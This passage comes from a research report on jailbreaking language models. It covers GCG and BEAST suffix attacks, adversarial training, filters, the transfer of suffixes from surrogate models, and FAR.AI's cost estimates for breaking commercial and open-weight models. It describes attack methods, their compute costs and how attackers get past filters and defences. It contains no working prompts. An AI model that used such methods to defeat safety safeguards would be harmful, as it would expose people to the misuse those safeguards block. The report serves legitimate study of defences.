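They prove a bound on the error of a much simpler model, a one-layer linear transformer that learns to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its prompt. If the attacker corrupts $M_{\text{test}}$ examples and training used $M_{\text{train}}$ corrupted examples, the part of the bound that depends on these lengths grows as

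$$\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}$$

If an attack is four times as long, the corrupted sections used in training need to be only twice as long to keep this constant. A real chat model may not behave the same way, so the experiments are better evidence.

The team trained five models and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. For GCG, the correlation between the success rate and $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ was above 0.7 on every model. The correlation was weaker for BEAST, which wasn't used in training. On Llama-3-8B, it was 0.26 and not statistically significant.

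The next table compares this training with circuit breakers, the defence that works on a model's internal activity. Each figure is the percentage of 100 requests for which a trained judge found at least one of ten replies harmful.

| Model and defence | GCG, 20 tokens | GCG, 120 tokens | BEAST, 20 tokens | BEAST, 120 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 21 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
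| Mistral-7B, trained on 20-token suffixes | 7 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on 30-token suffixes | 8 | 5 | 19 | 22 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on 20-token suffixes | 6 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on 30-token suffixes | 2 | 1 | 12 | 10 |

Training on short suffixes protected against much longer ones. With 120-token suffixes, GCG, which was used in training, almost never succeeds against the trained Llama-3-8B, but BEAST still succeeds on 10 to 15% of requests. A developer who tests a model only with the attack used in training will overestimate how safe it is.

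Protection against attacks that don't use suffixes was uneven. DeepInception's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 76% to zero after training on suffixes of 20 tokens or more. PAIR's fell only from 84% to 42–55%, and longer training suffixes didn't help. DeepInception always uses the same fictional template, whereas PAIR can try a different prompt when the model refuses.

### Why a cheap attack matters inside the training loop

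Adversarial training has to repeat the attack as the model changes, because suffixes found earlier may no longer work. Fu and colleagues made 125 updates with eight new jailbreak prompts in each, or 1,000 searches per model. At 20.6 minutes per search, the time Paulus and colleagues measured for GCG, those searches would take two weeks on one GPU. They would take 17 hours at one minute per search, and less than three hours at 10 seconds, BEAST's time with k = 3 on Vicuna-7B.

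The team instead cut GCG to 150 steps with 64 candidates each, for a total of 9,600 candidates per search, about a twenty-seventh of the original number. Training Vicuna-7B on 20-token suffixes then took 13.8 hours, or about 50 seconds per search including the training. The result about short suffixes is useful because training on 50-token suffixes took 20.4 hours.

They also used BEAST in the training loop for Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. After training on 30-token suffixes, success rates for both GCG and BEAST fell from nearly 100% to around 20% at every suffix length they tested. This shows that an attack without gradients can produce good training material, but not that it saves time. The team kept 64 partial suffixes and tried 16 continuations of each, so building a 30-token suffix meant scoring nearly 30,000 candidates, three times as many as with their shortened GCG. They don't report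 the training time.

A narrower beam would be much faster, but the model might learn less from it, since a weak search soon stops finding prompts that the model gets wrong as it improves. None of these studies measured how weak the attack can be before the training stops helping.

### Skipping the token search

Continuous adversarial training avoids the slow search over tokens by working on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model converts its input tokens into. It uses gradients to find small adjustments to these lists that make a harmful reply more likely. The adjusted lists usually don't match any real token, so nobody could type them, but the model can still learn to refuse them.

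Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, used ten gradient steps per prompt. By the usual approximation, this takes about as much computation as 30 forward passes, compared with 9,600 scorings for the shortened GCG. Training Vicuna-7B on 480 adversarial examples took 16 minutes, or about 2 seconds per example, compared with about 50 seconds for each of the 1,000 examples in the 2025 study. It is unclear from the papers whether the hardware was the same.

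It isn't obvious why training on impossible inputs should protect against attacks that use real text. Fu and Wang prove that in a simple linear transformer, a bound on the error under attack falls as the permitted adjustments get larger. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches its input in different directions. It is lower when none of these values is very large or very small, so they added a penalty on the variance of the values to the training loss.

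They tested both versions with six attacks. The table gives BEAST's success rate, averaged over five replies per prompt, and the model's usefulness, measured by how often Llama-3-70B chose its answers over an older OpenAI model's, after adjusting for length. All figures are percentages.

| Model | BEAST, before | BEAST, standard | BEAST, with penalty | Usefulness, before | Usefulness, standard | Usefulness, with penalty |
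|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82 | 14 | 16 | 77 | 37 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 66 | 5 | 7 | 91 | 16 | 29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18 | 17 | 10 | 87 | 68 | 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 4 | 9 | 86 | 46 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 21 | 15 | 91 | 77 | 74 |
| Gemma-2B | 37 | 11 | 10 | 64 | 42 | 40 |

Sixteen minutes of training made BEAST far less successful on most of the models, but all of them became less useful. Mistral-7B lost so much usefulness that BEAST's low success rate on it is weak evidence of better refusals, because a model that answers ordinary questions badly will probably answer harmful ones badly too. On Llama-2, standard training hardly changed BEAST's success rate but lowered usefulness by 19 points.

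Fu and Wang report that the penalty gives a better balance between safety and usefulness. It did on Vicuna, but on Llama-3.1-8B the model with the penalty was both less useful and easier to break with BEAST. The version with the penalty also gives the adversarial examples a weight of 0.1 instead of the standard version's 0.5, and this lower weight alone could preserve more usefulness. Varying the strength of the penalty changed the results surprisingly little.

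The averages also don't show how often an attacker with several tries would succeed. If at least one harmful reply in five counts as a success, BEAST still succeeded on 30% of requests to Vicuna trained with the penalty, compared with 92% before that training.

### What stored suffixes can show

Developers who don't want to build their own tests can use an open-source scanner such as garak, which sends a model many kinds of attack and checks the replies. Its documentation lists a BEAST probe, which has no stored prompts and instead runs the search against the model under test. This probe and the one that runs GCG from scratch are both off by default.

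The suffix probe that garak runs by default uses precomputed GCG suffixes. It combines 13 stored suffixes with two harmful requests, making 26 prompts. The probe takes seconds and works on a model that returns only text, so it is a sensible first check. A model that fails has a serious problem, because strings that anyone can download are enough to bypass its refusals.

A pass means much less. A search fitted the suffixes to particular weights, so they may fail on another model only because its weights are different. A developer could also pass by adding the 26 prompts to the training data, or by blocking the 13 strings, without making the model any harder to attack with a new search. For the two averages at the start of this section, the stored prompts count as another fixed list. To estimate the worst case, a tester has to turn on a probe that runs a search, which for BEAST requires access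 to the model's probabilities.

### Attackers who adapt

The same problem affects tests of new defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) designed attacks to counter 12 published defences. According to Ehghaghi and colleagues, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the papers introducing the defences had reported success rates near zero. Testing defences this way follows ordinary computer security, where engineers assume that the attacker knows how the system works. An attacker who knows about a defence will search for attacks that get past it.

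Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes act through the template tokens, and proposed a defence that limits this effect. It reduces the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to those tokens to a tenth of their normal size. On 1,500 GCG prompts, the defence cut the success rate from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama-3.1, and lowered scores on two tests of usefulness by at most about two points. However, the prompts had already been tried on the undefended models. An attacker could run GCG with the defence switched on and look for suffixes that spread their influence over more of the attention. The experiment didn't measure how much harder that search would be.

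The adversarial training studies go further, because they ran new searches against the trained models, but they still used standard versions of the attacks. None of them tried changing the template after the first one failed, the approach that worked on R2D2.

Ehghaghi and colleagues reply that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable. Security engineers rate a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it, and most attackers won't attempt an attack that costs more than it earns. On this view, a defence that turns a one-minute search into a one-week search is useful even if the search eventually succeeds.

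This is a reasonable goal, but an attacker will choose the working method that needs the least compute, so a developer has to raise the minimum across all attacks. In the Tulu 3 and Qwen3 results, JailBroken always needed the least. Tulu's later stages halved that minimum, from 52 to 26 trillion FLOPs per attack. Safety training on Qwen3-4B raised it slightly, from 21 to 25 trillion, and the sharp rise in GCG's success rate didn't change it because GCG still needed much more compute.

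All of these attacks take very little compute. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would do 25 trillion in a quarter of a second, and even the 521 trillion that GCG needed on Tulu's preference-trained version would take about five seconds. The paper's totals are too low, and correcting them would multiply these times by about four. Attacks designed for each model would probably need even less compute, and Ehghaghi and colleagues list the lack of such attacks as a limitation. Attackers can also reuse a successful template or suffix, so after one person finds it, many others may use it with almost no further computation.

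## What it costs to break deployed models in 2026

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it costs to break four commercial models. The team, from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, looked for jailbreaks that work on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in a given subject. In July 2026 it found them for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, at an average of $58 each, and for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of $278 each. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The prices cover query fees but not labour, and they measure a company's whole defence, not only its refusal training.

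### Why one-GPU results don't carry over

Researchers developed most of the fast attacks on open models with about seven billion weights. Companies that run commercial models hide the weights, and they often hide the token probabilities that BEAST and random search need.

The largest models also don't fit on one GPU. Moonshot, a Chinese company, puts its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). At one byte per weight, just storing a model that size would fill the memory of 38 A100s.

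Commercial services often add filters, which are separate classifiers that check the user's message, the reply or both. An attack then has to succeed twice:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{filters let it through} \mid \text{model complies})$$

In the last section's example, a suffix raised the soup chatbot's chance of giving a recipe to 72%. If a separate filter catches 95% of recipes, the user gets one 3.6% of the time. The filter also makes it harder to search for a suffix that works, because an attacker who receives only an error message can't tell whether the model would have complied.

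Finally, the company can close an attacker's account. A BEAST run with k = 15 scores 8,775 candidates for a single request, and that many near-identical harmful prompts from one customer would be easy to notice. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) notes that attackers who go from model to model may attract the attention of security staff before they find a weak one, a risk that FAR.AI's prices don't include.

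### Carrying a suffix to another model

Attackers usually find suffixes for closed models by searching on an open model, called the surrogate. Using several surrogates should help, because a suffix that relies on a quirk of one model will probably score badly on the others.

After publishing BEAST, Sadasivan and colleagues fitted suffixes to Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together and tested them on other models. They reported success rates of 88% on Mistral-7B, 40% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12% on GPT-4 Turbo. The Mistral figure is weak evidence of transfer, since that model complied with 43% of plain requests in the one-minute test. Their released code also uses keyword matching to measure success.

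In a newer test by Ehghaghi and colleagues, the open model Qwen3-8B stood in for a closed one. GCG suffixes generated on a surrogate model succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests within ten steps. The paper is inconsistent about which surrogate was used. Its set-up description names the preference-trained version of Tulu 3 with eight billion weights, but its results name Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion.

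The surrogate was more likely the small Qwen model. The paper also reports the success gained per FLOP, which implies at most about 30 trillion FLOPs per request at a 15% success rate. GCG needed 20 trillion to break half the requests on the small Qwen model and 521 trillion on the Tulu model. If the surrogate was Qwen2.5, the suffixes only had to transfer between two models from the same developer, which may be easier than transferring to another company's model.

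The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off, which Ehghaghi and colleagues take as a sign that more computation wouldn't help. But the searches were very short, so a full GCG run might still produce suffixes that transfer better.

### How FAR.AI puts a price on a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester specified another 500 by hand. The team calls the first method random search, but unlike the token search of the same name, it doesn't change prompts in response to the target. The team left out GCG and other iterative attacks because it considered them too expensive to run on this scale.

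The 360 test requests cover five subjects, with 72 in each. The team first tried every combination on eight requests per subject. Combinations that worked on at least half of the eight went on to 24 more, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and subject.

The headline price is the total spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Random search found 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini, which implies totals of about $3,700 and $5,000. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the team also estimated the expected cost of finding the first:

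$$\text{cost} = \text{price per query} \times \text{queries per candidate} \times \text{candidates per success} \times \text{redundancy}$$

This attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The rest get 103 queries in total, enough to distinguish, at conventional error rates, a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%.

Suppose a query costs three cents, 5% of candidates pass the first test, and one in 100 is a universal jailbreak. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 queries per candidate, which cost about 38 cents. Finding one universal jailbreak takes 100 candidates on average and costs about $38.

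The redundancy factor raises the estimate when the successful jailbreaks share many components. Timm and colleagues argue that ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten different ideas. This is hard to justify if an attacker draws candidates at random, since ten similar successes in a pool are as easy to hit as ten different ones. Grok's price for cyberattack requests is $24 in the announcement, which uses the simple average, but $206 when calculated as the cost of a first jailbreak. The redundancy factor may explain part of the difference.

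Both prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They exclude the work of building it, writing the test requests and checking the replies. They also can't be converted into GPU minutes. Running BEAST for one minute on hardware the attacker controls produces a suffix for one request, while FAR.AI's price covers a reusable prompt and the queries needed to show that it is reliable.

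Skilled labour made a large difference. Of the 500 combinations that the tester chose, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok in at least one subject and 231 (46%) were for Gemini, compared with 6% and 2% of the random combinations. Someone with that tester's experience would probably need only a few tries on either model and spend very little on queries.

### How reliable are the results?

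The team avoided two problems that affect many of the earlier success rates. First, it sent every plain request ten times as a control. Grok gave at least one harmful reply to 15 of its 360 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none, so repeated sampling can't explain the jailbreaks. Second, it checked the automated judges against human labels. They wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed replies as successes, far too few to give a useless prompt a 75% success rate.

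The judges were more likely to miss real successes. They missed 23.6% overall, and if that rate applied to every attack, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to average 75%. In biology they missed a third, and at that rate even a perfect jailbreak would average 67% and usually fail the test. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because ten of the tester's combinations passed in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the team probably undercounted jailbreaks, especially in biology.

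The technical report counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in one subject, and none worked in biology. The announcement therefore overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every subject.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the team estimates with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. This is because when 1,000 random candidates all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%. The bound is the same for all 12 combinations of model and subject where the team found no universal jailbreak. Since the formula depends on each model's query price, the shared figure looks like a common cap. The bound applies only to this pool of prompts, and a different kind of attack could cost much less.

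According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic made it available again on July 1 after fixing the problem. FAR.AI then tested it in the week of July 13. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, although the time needed rose from 10 minutes for some models to seven hours for their successors six months later.

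### Refusal training or filters?

Timm and colleagues also recorded how often each service rejected a plain request before the model produced any text. The table gives these rates, averaged over the two halves of the request set, and the estimated cost of a first universal jailbreak for the two models that had any.

| Subject | Fable 5, blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | Grok 4.5, blocked | Grok 4.5, cost |
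|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | none found | 82% | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Fable 5's filters stopped every plain request, so these results are almost no evidence of how well its refusal training would work alone. The clearest contrast is Gemini, whose service blocked almost nothing in advance outside biology, where the model itself refused nearly every plain request. The jailbreaks worked in those subjects, but the team found no universal jailbreak in biology, where the service blocked nearly everything.

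This suggests that filters provided much of the protection, but blocking plain requests isn't enough. Grok's service blocked 39% of plain chemical requests, so a jailbreak that succeeds on 75% of them must get past the filter on some. In contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked few plain requests about chemicals, explosives or radiological and nuclear threats, yet the team found no universal jailbreak there either. OpenAI may have trained the model to refuse more firmly, or other filters may have caught the attacks or the replies. Only OpenAI could settle this, by running the same prompts with the filters off.

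Davies's results fit the view that resistance to jailbreaks depends on where companies put their effort. Breaking safeguards against biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

### Open-weight models

Refusal training matters more for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's filters. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, through the company's own service (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every plain request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three attacks succeeded on 98 to 100% of requests in every subject.

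The team measured the attacker's working time, which the leaderboard's prices leave out. The three attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The 15-minute attack reused a prompt that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on 100% of requests. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

FAR.AI got a similar result for a newer model in November. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report that Kimi complied with 0.3% of plain requests and up to 99.4% of requests under attack. For both models, the refusal rate on plain requests was almost useless for predicting how they would respond to an attacker.

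A developer can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. As a precaution, Moonshot reduced Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. A jailbreak can't bring back an ability that a model no longer has, although further training might.

### Newer tests of closed models

Google and OpenAI have released new models since FAR.AI's July test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons on Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for chemical weapons on GPT-6.2 Astra.

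These rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's results, because the average could be low even if one prompt works nearly every time. They also understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. At 5.7% per attempt, ten independent attempts could succeed on up to 44% of requests.

Neither FAR.AI's prices nor Gray Swan's rates count the harmless questions a service refuses, so a service that blocked every question about chemistry would do very well on both. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that measures the trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. It combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common attacks.
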